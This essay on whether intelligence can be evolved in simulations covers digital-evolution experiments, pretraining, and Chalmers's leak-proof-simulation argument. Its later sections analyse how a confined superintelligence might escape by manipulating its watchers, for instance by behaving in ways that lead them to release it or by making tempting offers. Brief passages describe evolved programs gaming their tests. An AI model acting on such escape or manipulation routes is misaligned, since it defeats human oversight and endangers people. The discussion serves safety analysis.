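History can have a large measured effect even if nothing prevents populations that start behind from eventually catching up. If a founder already performs many of the rewarded functions, its descendants start ahead and have less to gain, which increases the measured effect of history and reduces that of adaptation. This head start mostly disappears when the old functions are no longer rewarded, which may be why adaptation then matters so much more.

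These results count against the idea that a long history usually locks a population into one way of life. They are weaker evidence about whether history can block a particular ability, because fitness combines the rewards for dozens of functions. A population could do well overall and still lack a function that a later development required. Eleven of Lenski's twelve bacterial populations, for example, thrived without being able to use citrate.

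### Why progress levels off

An organism in the 2003 experiment that performs all nine functions can improve further only by copying itself more efficiently. Life on Earth seems to have no such limit. Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off, and they have struggled to achieve this on a computer. A comparison of the fossil record with two artificial systems found that adaptive innovation trended upward only in the fossils.

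Hannun thinks a drive toward greater complexity is arguably one of the key things digital evolution lacks, though he acknowledges that people disagree about how to define complexity and open-endedness. A program that printed longer and longer random strings could satisfy a bad definition, because each string would be new, but the output wouldn't be progress. Standard measures of information don't solve the problem, because they are highest for complete disorder. Hannun wants a measure that peaks somewhere between order and disorder, but the proposed measures are hard to compute and often depend on the modeler's assumptions.

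He describes several things that might make organisms more complex. One is randomness. The first organisms were about as simple as life can be, so lineages that changed at random had more room to become complex than to become simpler. Another is an arms race, in which predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, keep making life harder for each other. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports evidence for this from Avida. Organisms can also create new niches, because each way of life leaves by-products that other organisms can use. A tree, for example, provides shade, dead wood and fruit, and the organisms that use them leave by-products of their own.

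Copying must also be accurate enough for genomes to grow in a simulation. In the 2003 experiment, each instruction had a 0.25 percent chance of being replaced by another when an organism copied it. A genome of 50 instructions was copied without such errors 88 percent of the time. At the same rate, a genome of 1,000 instructions would be copied without them 8 percent of the time, and one of 5,000 only about four times in a million. If most of those instructions mattered, selection could not preserve the longer genomes. The designer would have to lower the error rate as genomes grew, or let the organisms evolve more accurate copying.

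### Worlds that generate their own challenges

If progress stops because creatures run out of challenges, an obvious remedy is to have the program create new ones. POET, which researchers at Uber built in 2019, does this for two-legged walkers that cross obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world. It starts with easy ground and regularly makes altered copies of its courses, keeping a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers. The program improves each walker's controller on that walker's own course by making small random changes to the controller. It also tries walkers on one another's courses and transfers those that do better than the current walker.

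These transfers can help in the same way as Avida's simpler functions. A walker may learn something on one course that helps it on a much harder one, even if training on the harder course from the start would have failed. The designer doesn't have to know beforehand which courses will be useful. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows the right series of rewards for producing intelligence, since a program could search for the series as well as the creatures.

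DeepMind's XLand (2021) applied a similar idea to three-dimensional games. A generator combined terrain, objects, players and goals into a huge number of tasks, and the training process kept choosing tasks at a useful level of difficulty. The trained agents could handle some games they had never encountered in training. But people had designed the agents' neural networks, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network to earn more reward. XLand is therefore stronger evidence that varied worlds can produce fairly general abilities than that evolution can produce minds with those abilities.

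Both systems also have the kind of limit that Roli and colleagues described with LEGO bricks. POET can make a gap wider or the ground rougher, but it can't add a door. XLand can combine its goals and objects in new ways, but it can't add a kind of interaction that its generator doesn't allow. Such systems can keep producing new challenges for a long time without ever producing one that rewards language or planning years ahead.

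*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* proposes a richer ecology in which programs compete for energy, form food chains and engage in arms races. It predicts that analogical reasoning and intrinsic motivation will emerge without being rewarded directly. But the framework is theoretical, and Tierra and Avida had competition and arms races without producing either trait.

### Replicators that nobody designed

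Avida's organisms also had human help at the start. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), most Avida experiments start with a hand-written organism because the system's designers assumed that self-replicators were too rare to find by chance. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) describes how Adami and LaBar later tested this assumption by generating billions of random programs, a tiny fraction of which could copy themselves.

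*Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports that the way the first replicator copies itself affects which new traits its descendants evolve, probably because some replicators can lengthen their genomes more easily than others. Someone who starts with a hand-written organism may therefore, without knowing it, rule out later developments or make them much easier.

In *Computational life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) went further by removing the separate test for replication. They started with a digital "soup" of random programs, repeatedly joined two of them, ran the pair as a single program and separated them again. A running program could change its own code and its partner's. The researchers set no goal or reward, but programs that copied themselves over their partners eventually appeared and spread.

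This striking result is about how evolution can begin. It has little bearing on whether evolution leads to intelligence, since an engineer can write the first replicator. The soup also depended on a programming language in which short programs can copy things. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that self-replicating programs always rely on the interpreter that runs them. He doesn't consider this a defect, since every organism relies on physics and chemistry that it did not make. But an engineer has to choose the interpreter, and that choice may determine how easily replicators appear.

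### Language models that reproduce

Hintze's own experiments use language models as the organisms. Given a fixed prompt, the model produces a string of text that serves as its genome. A surrounding program runs this string as code, which builds a new model and trains it on the same string, so the new model learns to produce that string too. The system draws each character at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, and any mistakes in the string are mutations.

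The first working genome was 1,791 bytes long. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal because it broke the code. So Hintze added 48 lines that worked like genes and together set the new model's size, learning rate and other properties. A mistake in one of these lines only changed a value somewhat. He then started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor replicator, whose offspring were exact copies only 5.5 percent of the time.

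He measures the compute needed for replication as the FLOP used to train a new model, which he calculates by multiplying the number of training steps by the FLOP used in the first step. Each organism had a budget of 40 trillion FLOP, which had to cover its own training, and it could have one offspring for every trillion left over. The original organism used 15.6 trillion on training, so it had 24 offspring. Organisms could therefore succeed by training with less compute or by copying themselves more accurately.

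Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent because of two mutations. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two genes at once. One mutation happened to give the new models a slightly larger network, and the other a faster learning rate. Selection improved the replicators only by adjusting settings that a person had provided.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents according to how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. This is a small example of Pigliucci's worry about artificial selection, because the organisms scored very well on the test while doing very badly at what it was supposed to measure.

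Hintze also gave a replicator the task of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The controller was a table of 64 letters in the genome, and the task required two bits of memory. One lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps. Using a language model showed that a replicator could carry and improve a useful ability, but it did not make the search more powerful, since the same search without one progressed about as fast.

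In another experiment, the organisms passed on their networks' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and ran code that mutated them. Most mutations that had any effect damaged the code for replication. At the highest mutation rate, 12 of 100 populations independently evolved a way to switch off mutation, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Evolution can also level off this way because selection usually favors accurate copying in the short term, and a digital organism, unlike a living one, can copy itself perfectly.

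More capable models take far more computation to reproduce. Hintze estimates that originally training Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available language models, took about 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 16 generations of 100 offspring would take about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly a third of the largest published training run. Hintze tried a method that needs less computation, in which the child learned from text the parent generated. After about two days of training on a powerful rented processor, the child copied the genome well but kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests.

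A commercial language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the genomes that these models evolved from and ran the experiments under Hintze's direction. When he gave other language models a description of the task, five of nine flagship models wrote a genome that replicated for at least two generations, while none of the 18 smaller models he ran locally did. Every working genome used the transformer, a network design that people had invented and refined.

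### Language models that propose the mutations

Most random changes to a computer program break it. A language model trained on human code can suggest changes that are much more likely to work, so several recent systems use one instead of random mutation. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, starts with a program and an automatic way to score it. Language models suggest edits, the system tests the results, and the better programs go into later prompts as examples to improve on. It has found better methods for some problems in mathematics and computing, including ways to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps.

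The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the same procedure to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. The system archives more than the current best version, because a mediocre version may lead to a better one later, as a harmful mutation sometimes led to EQU. The agent's tools and working methods can change, but its underlying language model stays the same.

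Some successors from 2026 change the models as well. Hintze cites one system that merges and mutates the weights of a population of language models, and another that evolves small sets of additional weights for an otherwise fixed model. He also proposes, but has not tested, a system in which a model copies its weights and trains the copy on a collection of text that it inherits and varies.

All these systems use variation and selection, and they can be very useful, but they don't test whether evolution can produce intelligence from scratch. The language model that suggests the edits has learned from text written by people, who are products of evolution and thousands of years of culture. People also supply the starting program and decide how to score the results. Similarly, breeding a faster racehorse from two champions would teach us very little about how likely horses were to evolve from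 bacteria.

Suppose that one random mutation in a million improves a program, but one in ten of a language model's suggestions does. Using the model then reduces the number of tests needed to find an improvement by a factor of 100,000. This is the saving Turing hoped for from an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause. An engineer is entitled to use it, since the goal is to produce AI by any means. But it doesn't show that evolution itself needed 100,000 times less work than we thought, because most of the work took place before the language model existed.

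### What the experiments support

The absence of intelligence in these worlds is weak evidence that evolving it is impossible, because the experiments have been too small to expect even a worm to evolve. A population in the 2003 Avida study had 3,600 organisms that each executed an average of 30 instructions per update for 100,000 updates, or about 10^10 instructions in all. Even if simulating each instruction took 1,000 operations, the total would be only 10^13, compared with 10^41 FLOP for Cotra's evolution anchor.

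But these successes don't support a confident prediction that larger experiments will produce human-level intelligence. That would require a world in which abilities keep accumulating as computation increases. Researchers could test this by running the same world with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much computation and checking whether organisms keep evolving abilities that build on earlier ones. The 2003 version of Avida would fail this test once a population had mastered all nine functions, however large the computer. None of the other systems has clearly passed it over a range that would justify extrapolating that far.

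The experiments are good evidence against the strictest form of the complexity objection, in which a complex ability depends on one exact sequence of events. Twenty-three populations evolved EQU by different routes, and no particular simpler function was necessary. The experiments also support premise (b) of the substitution argument for modest abilities, as long as the designer or the world provides rewards along the way. A defender of the evolutionary argument still has to explain where such rewards would come from for general intelligence. The best-performing recent systems don't answer this question because they start with what people already know.

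## Learning from human data instead of repeating evolution

The most capable AI systems learned from text that people had written, rather than evolving in a simulated world. A language model is a neural network with billions of weights, which start out random. Engineers first train it in a stage called pretraining. They collect trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet, and have the network predict each one from those before it. The network gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives the actual token a probability p, its error is −log₂ p, so a probability of 1/4 means an error of 2 bits and a probability of 1/2 means 1 bit. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. By the end of pretraining, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, and it has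 picked up many facts and some ability to reason. Engineers then train it further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning.

Pretraining doesn't repeat evolution's process. Nothing reproduces during pretraining, and no variants compete. The feedback is also much richer, because gradient descent uses the error on every token to correct every weight, while natural selection responds only to how many offspring an animal leaves. But pretraining might achieve the same result in another way, and it might also depend on things that evolution produced.

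### A crude substitute

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led Tesla's self-driving project, calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He notes that a newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not learn this so quickly by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward, so he concludes that evolution has encoded a powerful starting point in its DNA. An artificial network with billions of random weights needs a starting point too. Karpathy says we are not going to re-run evolution to get one, but we have mountains of internet documents to use for pretraining.

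In Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he describes an early OpenAI project in which an agent without a good starting point tried to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. Engineers now build such agents on top of language models, which already encode roughly what a web page is for. Pretraining gives the agent a starting point for learning, as evolution did for the zebra.

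Karpathy doesn't think the results are alike. He calls language models "ghosts" rather than animals because they are imperfect statistical copies of what people have written. They might become more like animals with further training, or stay as different from animals as planes are from birds. Unsigned notes, also titled *Animals vs Ghosts*, report that he repeated the comparison in a 2026 talk and admitted that it might be only "a little bit of philosophizing".

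The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Karpathy, objected that evolution mostly gives us an algorithm for acquiring knowledge during our lives, whereas pretraining seems to supply the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both. The network memorizes a great deal, but it also develops procedures for learning from its input. For example, a model shown a few solved problems of an unfamiliar kind can often solve the next one without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Karpathy suspects that the memorized knowledge holds models back, and he would like to remove much of it and keep only a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability. Nobody had isolated such a core when he said this, so it was a research goal and not evidence that pretraining had found the same thing as evolution.

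### What a genome can specify

The genome's capacity limits how much evolution can give an animal at birth. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behavior is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Some closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups fostered by another species still dig their biological parents' kind of burrow. But the genome is far too small to list each of a brain's connections, so it has to compress them into rules for growing a brain, a constraint Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck".

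The genome is far too small to list each of the brain's connections separately. Cotra's genome anchor is based on 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Identifying one neuron among 10 billion takes about 33 bits, so a list of where each synapse leads would take at least 3.3 × 10^15 bits, more than 500,000 times what the genome can hold. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022) also puts the gap at orders of magnitude. Both comparisons are with an arbitrary circuit. A real brain has a lot of repeated structure, which takes much less information to describe, just as one sentence can describe a grid of any size.

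The rules can leave the details to experience. When a young rat first explores an open space, it forms "place cells", neurons that become active when it is in a particular spot. The rat is born with the tendency to form these cells but learns the map they make. Zador explains why evolution uses both innate ability and learning. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, and a competitor starts at 50 percent and needs a month of learning to catch up, the first will win, other things being equal. But if the environment changes within an animal's lifetime, learning may eventually lead to better performance.

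Zador has also wondered whether the genome's limited capacity is what makes us so smart, according to an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works. An animal that can't inherit a separate reflex for every situation has to inherit general ways of coping. If so, a designer could limit the size of creatures' genomes to help with the earlier problem of creatures that pass tests by reflex. This is only a hypothesis, since nobody can repeat the evolution of mammals with a larger genome.

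Evolution's work may be hard to replace despite the bottleneck. Its result fits on a cheap memory card, but a short answer can be very hard to find. A 20-digit lock combination fits on a scrap of paper, yet a thief may need 10^20 attempts to guess it. The size of the genome limits how much an engineer would have to write down, but it does not show how much searching evolution did or how lucky it was.

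The bottleneck does show that a model's weights are a poor match for a genome. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome. In this respect, pretraining is more like a single person's learning than like evolution.

| | Evolution | One person's learning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes | Connections in a brain | Weights of a network |
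| Feedback | Number of offspring | Whatever the person senses and does | Error on each token |
| Starting point | Simple replicators | A brain grown from evolved rules | A designed network with random weights |
| Size of the result | Under 1 gigabyte | Uncertain, but probably much larger | About 140 gigabytes for 70 billion weights |

Pretraining differs from a person's learning mainly in its starting point. A child begins with what evolution put into the brain, while a network begins with only what its designers put into its structure and training method. If Zador is right that the innate part is large, pretraining has to make up for much of it, as Karpathy thinks. If the innate part is small, the designers' work is a better counterpart to evolution than pretraining is.

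### Engineers in the place of evolution

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) is about artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to program code, learning during life to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. The only counterpart to evolution is the engineers who write the code.

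Byrnes expects people to design an AGI's learning algorithm themselves, as they have designed every well-known one so far. He argues against the prediction that an automated search will do most of the design work and that people won't understand what it finds. Automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer but work by fairly simple principles.

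The length of each trial is a particular problem for copying evolution's search. A human brain needs years to develop common sense. If a candidate algorithm needed only a month, ten years would allow 120 trials in a row. If each trial showed only whether the new candidate was better than the old one, the search would yield at most 120 bits of information. That is enough to adjust some settings, but almost certainly not to design a mind. Running a million trials in parallel and choosing the best candidate would yield only about 20 bits a month instead of one, while using a million times as much computing.

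Byrnes adds that a mind found by blind search would probably run slowly. If it needed a memory, the search might build one out of the multiplications that neural networks perform, even though the computer's memory chip would do the job far better. A programmer who understood what the system needed would use the chip.

The history of language models supports part of Byrnes's view. People designed the transformer and its training methods, and no leading model came from re-running evolution. But gradient descent produced abilities that nobody had designed, including in-context learning. Byrnes conceded that the comparison with evolution might work for a system whose training gave it both a store of knowledge and its own way of extending that knowledge. He thought GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had at least part of this, but he doubted that its successors would lead to AGI. Pretraining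 therefore lies between his two pictures, because engineers design the learner but an automated search finds much of what makes it capable, including some of the ways it learns.

### Sutton's case against human data

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also opposes copying evolution's search, but he thinks human data is the wrong replacement. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers who build in human knowledge make progress in the short term but lose in the long run to general methods that use more computation. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and its successor AlphaZero surpassed it by playing only against itself.

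Many people who build language models see them as an application of this lesson because the models improve with more computation. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that the models also contain an enormous amount of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He describes an intelligent system as one that has a goal, tries things and sees what happens. He says a language model learns what a person would say rather than how the world will respond to its actions. He also argues that the world is too big to teach in advance, so a system that stops learning when its training ends will lack much of what it needs.

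Patel answered that human text gives a model a starting point from which it sometimes gets things right, so it can then learn from experience. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He accepted that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later, but objected that in practice they get locked into the first approach. He admitted that he was speculating about why. His warning may be good advice for a research field, but it doesn't show that the combination can't work.

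Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Squirrels learn about the world without lessons or books, so they seem to show that experience is enough. Karpathy rejects the example because a squirrel's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He also thinks AlphaZero proves little, since Go is a simple, closed game. Both objections seem right. Experience is enough for a squirrel because evolution has prepared its brain, so anyone who starts with an unprepared network and no human data must supply what the squirrel inherited. The genomic bottleneck offers some hope for Sutton's approach, since it suggests that this inheritance might be compact enough for people to design, but nobody has done so.

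Sutton and Patel also disagree about culture. Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that no one could work them all out alone. Each generation has to copy its elders, and useful changes accumulate. Sutton accepted this account but considered culture a small addition to basic learning by trial and error. He may be right about the evolution of brains, but culture matters a great deal to what text can provide. In the Karpathy interview, Patel cited the AI researcher Quintin Pope's observation that people seem to have had modern brains about 60,000 years ago but began farming only about 10,000 years ago. Much of the time in between may have gone into building up knowledge to pass on. A language model's training data contains the results of this process, so developers don't have to repeat it.

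### How far this route has gone

In 2019, Zador thought AI should aim first for the intelligence of a mouse, because the step from mouse to human might be fairly small. At the time, no network could match a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Training on human text has since produced systems that can do advanced mathematics, though no one first built an AI with the intelligence of a mouse.

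These systems gained their abilities in almost the opposite order from evolution. Patel remarked to Sutton that AI could solve difficult mathematics problems, which almost no animal can do, but could not keep learning throughout its life, as all mammals seem to. Sutton recognized this as Moravec's paradox, named after the same Hans Moravec who defended the evolutionary argument in the 1970s. Zador quotes Moravec's explanation that evolution has worked on perception and movement for about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because we have not yet mastered it. If that is right, human text is a good source for learning abstract thought but a poor one for the older abilities, which people use without being able to describe them.

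Success in mathematics is evidence for the combination of human text and reinforcement learning that Patel defended, not for human text alone, since engineers use both. It doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because he treats mathematics as a separate case. Software agents are a harder test, because they have to act and respond to what happens. Karpathy said in late 2025 that he used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but that they still seemed like gifted children with perfect memories who didn't really know what they were doing.

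The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that language models are generally intelligent. The computer scientist Yann LeCun goes further, claiming that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He doesn't object to learning without labels or rewards, which is how pretraining works. Zador quotes an older remark of LeCun's that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it.

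Marcus could be right about present systems even if LeCun is wrong about their successors. Karpathy took roughly this position in his interview. He thought AGI was about a decade away because agents still couldn't keep learning on the job, among other failings, but he considered these problems solvable. He was describing the agents of 2025, so some of his criticisms may be out of date. But in 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years.

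Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, which a mathematics competition doesn't measure. They also warn that systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, sometimes because test questions have leaked into the training data. But they find that experts who share definitions, organizations and data still reach very different conclusions. Better definitions would therefore not end the dispute between LeCun and the companies that build language models.

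### What success would show about evolution

If training on human data led to human-level AI, the conclusion of the evolutionary argument would be true. But this would not support premise 3″, that computers will soon be able to match the work of natural selection, because nobody would have used computers to do that work. Likewise, if every attempt to evolve intelligence in a simulation failed, that would not be evidence against training on text. Someone can consistently believe that human-level AI is coming soon and that nobody will ever replicate the evolution of intelligence.

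It is less clear whether success would support premise 2′, that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. If engineers found a fairly simple network and training method that led to general intelligence, one might infer that workable designs are common, as the Non-hard Intelligence scenario predicts. But the engineers, like the designers of AlphaEvolve, would have had help that evolution lacked, because the network learned from text written by beings who were already intelligent.

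A defender of the complexity objection can use this to reply that human text exists only because of an evolutionary and cultural history that nobody can repeat. Training a model on that text is a new way to use that history, so the model's intelligence still depends on it. Brain emulation also depends on that history, but it copies the brain itself, while pretraining copies what people have written.

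This is correct, so language models can't be evidence that intelligence is possible without a history like ours. Every invention depends on evolved inventors, but a language model depends on our history much more directly than the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, because it learns to reason from records of people reasoning. A system that reached human level from experience alone, as Sutton hopes, would depend on that history far less. People would still have designed it, but they would not have given it examples of the ability it was supposed to acquire.

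However, the rejoinder doesn't count against the feasibility of AI, because Chalmers's conclusion is about what people can produce, and people already have the text. Engineers don't need to repeat a history whose results they can copy. The complexity objection matters only if the text leaves out something essential. Text records what people concluded and some of how they got there, but not the wiring of their brains or most of what they saw and felt. LeCun and Sutton can be read as saying that what is missing is essential. If they are right, engineers would have to get it some other way, perhaps by letting systems act in the world, and might then face some of the difficulties that evolution did.

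Luck matters even less when AI learns from human data. If human intelligence was a one-in-10^1000 accident, re-running evolution would be hopeless, but the accident has already happened on Earth, and billions of pages record what humans have learned. Any civilization that can ask whether AI is feasible has had the same luck, and probably has its own records to train on.

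## Why a perfectly sealed simulation is unattainable

Chalmers's 2010 paper concludes that nobody can make a useful simulation perfectly leak-proof, though he has argued that creatures that evolve in a simulated world are safer to study because they need not even know that people exist. A language model, by contrast, learns in detail how people think from what they wrote. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, summarizes a talk in which Chalmers called simulated evolution the most plausible and safest route to AI++, provided that no information about us gets in. The New Atlantis, a magazine that covered the same talk, reports that he preferred monitoring the simulated minds to building constraints into them, because they would be so hard to predict.

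### Values that nobody wrote down

An engineer who programs an AI directly may be able to specify its goals, for example as a formula that scores each possible outcome, but an engineer who evolves one cannot. Chalmers points out that the second engineer controls the starting population, the rules of selection and the process, but only indirectly the values that result. He finds this particularly worrying because systems that evolved by reproducing as successfully as possible are not especially likely to defer to another species, such as ours.

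Such a system could be dangerous without wanting to hurt anyone. Chalmers gives the example of a powerful AI that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. People use space and energy that could go into research, so he thinks we couldn't expect to survive in the long run.

The engineer can use selection to gain some control, by letting creatures that act in approved ways leave more offspring. People bred wolves into dogs, which often defer to their owners. But selection acts on what creatures do, not why they do it. As long as helping others benefits the helper, a creature that helps because it cares about others will do no better than one that helps only for its own benefit, and no worse.

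A sealed world also contains no people. An engineer can favor creatures that treat one another well, but can't select for deference to humans without putting humans, or something like them, into the simulation, which would tell the creatures about us. A better seal therefore gives the engineer less control over how the creatures would treat us if they ever met us.

Chalmers considers the possibility that intelligence brings good values. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, and intelligence goes along with rationality, AI++ would be extremely moral. David Hume held that a being could be perfectly rational and value anything at all. Chalmers leans toward Hume, though he isn't certain, and nobody should risk a great deal on Hume being wrong. Some researchers hope instead to prove that an AI and all its successors will have good values. Chalmers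 calls this a kind of ideal but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI to come about this way. Someone who evolves minds will therefore want to watch them before giving them any access to our world.

### The argument against a perfect seal

Chalmers's ideal is to develop AI and AI+ in a virtual world from which nothing can leak out. The laws of that world would give its inhabitants no way to leave. They could even design better successors until they produced AI++, while we watched and decided whether it was safe to let them out.

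His argument that this is impossible, or at least pointless, has roughly these steps:

1. A simulation is useful or interesting to us only if it affects us, and at a minimum we have to observe it.
2. When we observe it, information leaves it and affects us.
3. People decide whether its inhabitants get more access to our world, and what people observe can change their minds.
4. An inhabitant that understands people well enough can work out what would persuade them, so information about us has to stay out as well.
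5. People design the simulated world, and its design carries some information about them.
6. Therefore, no useful simulation is perfectly sealed in either direction.

The first two steps show that a perfect seal is useless, but not that an imperfect one is dangerous. An astronomer who photographs a star receives information from it, and the star gains no power over her. A simulated mind is different because it might choose what to show the person watching, who can let it out.

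Chalmers suggests that an AI+ that could talk to us might offer to cure diseases, end poverty and save people who would otherwise die within days. Such an offer is harder to deal with because it might be sincere, and both a benign system and a dangerous one could make it. Chalmers thinks that even an AI++ that couldn't talk to us could easily model our psychology if it had read human texts, and then behave, while we watched, in whatever way would lead us to release it.

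Keeping information out of a simulation is difficult because the simulation's own design can provide clues. If it rounds every length to the same number of binary digits, for example, its physicists might discover this and infer that their world runs on a digital computer. Chalmers recommends removing such quirks and any other hints of design, but he expects an AI++ to find some that we missed. It might even act on the mere possibility that someone designed its world.

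The fitness function can also give the inhabitants evidence of a designer. If creatures that share food always do better than the rest of their physics would lead them to expect, they may suspect that someone wants them to share. Interventions during the simulation can create similar evidence, and the writer Gwern, commenting on Wood's post, doubts that a virtual world could grow an AI without constant data input and meddling. Wood says the inhabitants must not be able to discern our reactions to what they do, but an experimenter who changes the climate because a population has stagnated is reacting to them. Removing all these clues could also defeat the purpose of the simulation, if Heylighen is right that minds need rich surroundings to become intelligent.

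### From an imperfect seal to certain escape

Chalmers then makes the much stronger claim that if a superintelligence in a virtual world "wants to escape, it almost certainly will." This doesn't follow from the lack of a perfect seal, since a prison that lets inmates send letters isn't perfectly sealed either, but most inmates stay inside.

Since AI++ is to us roughly as we are to mice, we can test the claim by imagining that mice have locked a person in a steel box. If no mouse can open the box and the walls are strong enough, the person's intelligence doesn't help. If a mouse can open it by pressing a lever, the person might get out by putting cheese on the lever, but would need some cheese, a gap to push it through and the knowledge that mice like it. Intelligence can help find a way out only if one exists.

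Chalmers's claim is most convincing when the AI++ can talk to us freely. It can then choose from many things to say and learn about its listeners from their answers, and much less intelligent speakers have often changed people's minds. His claim is also plausible for an AI++ that has read our books and knows we are watching.

The argument is weaker for a mind that knows only its own world. Suppose the hints in that world fit a thousand kinds of watcher equally well, and each kind would respond to a different display. However intelligent the mind was, it would have a one in a thousand chance of guessing the right display, and a strange display might alarm the watchers into stopping the simulation. Chalmers could reply that some behavior would appeal to nearly any watcher. The watchers hope to find creatures that seem kind, useful and harmless, and would be very tempted to release them. So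 the danger is real even in this case, but "almost certainly" is too strong for an AI++ whose only information about us is the design of its world.

The claim also applies only to a system that wants to leave. Martin Budden, another commenter on Wood's post, expects intelligent inhabitants to ask where they came from, work out the answer and become curious about the world outside. He thinks they would probably regard us as jailers. Curiosity seems likely, but it doesn't imply a plan to leave, since people have wondered for thousands of years whether someone made the universe and very few have tried to leave it.

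### Watching early AI

Chalmers thinks confining AI++ to a virtual world may be hopeless, but that the prospects are better for the early stages of AI and AI+. He considers it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which we can observe such systems without giving them control over our world. He thinks starting with AI in a virtual world is almost certainly safer than starting with AI in physical bodies, which could act on us directly and compete with us for resources.

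He ends with a list of maxims. If possible, the first AI should be based on humans, through brain emulation or enhancement, because it would probably share our basic values. If not, engineers should give it human-friendly values and make it averse to creating successors. They should go slowly and create AI in virtual worlds. The other two maxims are "No red pills", after the pill that lets people leave the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*, and "Minimize input".

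The advice to go slowly matters a great deal for artificial evolution. At the billionfold speed that Shulman and Bostrom assume, the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees would take a little over two days, and 5,000 years of recorded history would take less than three minutes. An observer who checked the simulation once a week could find apes on one visit and a civilization older than ours on the next. To use the safe period that Chalmers describes, the experimenters would have to recognize that human-level intelligence was close and slow the simulation down before it appeared.

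Chalmers suggests slowing the simulation's clock if the inhabitants have undesirable properties. Switching it off may be unacceptable, since he thinks this would be a form of genocide if they are conscious. If they seem helpful, the experimenters could remove the barriers gradually, starting with limited communication. He suggests the time to decide might come when the inhabitants start designing systems as intelligent as themselves. The computer's limited speed would also restrain any intelligence explosion inside the simulation, which he thinks may not be a bad thing.

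### Simulations that nobody watches

If observing a simulation is the main source of danger, one solution is not to observe it. Chalmers raised this possibility in reply to the philosopher Jesse Prinz. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz argues that superintelligent beings would probably run a great many simulations of worlds like ours. He infers that we are probably simulated, and that our creators will probably destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them.

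Chalmers replies that most simulations in the history of the universe will probably run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might leave millions of them running overnight and collect statistics at the end. He thinks such beings may well be able to limit leaks enough that unobserved simulations pose little danger to them, in which case they would not need to destroy us.

Collecting statistics is still observation, so by Chalmers's earlier argument these simulations aren't perfectly sealed. But a single number gives the inhabitants very little influence over whoever reads it, especially if the inhabitants don't know what it measures. A simulation that reported nothing would be even safer, but nobody would have a reason to run it.

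Statistics could help test the luck objection. Suppose people could run a thousand simulated planets and have the computer report only how many produced creatures that built computers of their own. If 30 did, the chance of success on one such planet would be about 3 percent. If none did, a chance better than one in 300 would look unlikely, although the experiment couldn't distinguish one in a million from one in 10^1000. The programmers would need an automatic test that recognized a computer made of unfamiliar parts. They would also be learning about simulated planets rather than real ones. But even one genuine success would show that people can produce AI by evolving it.

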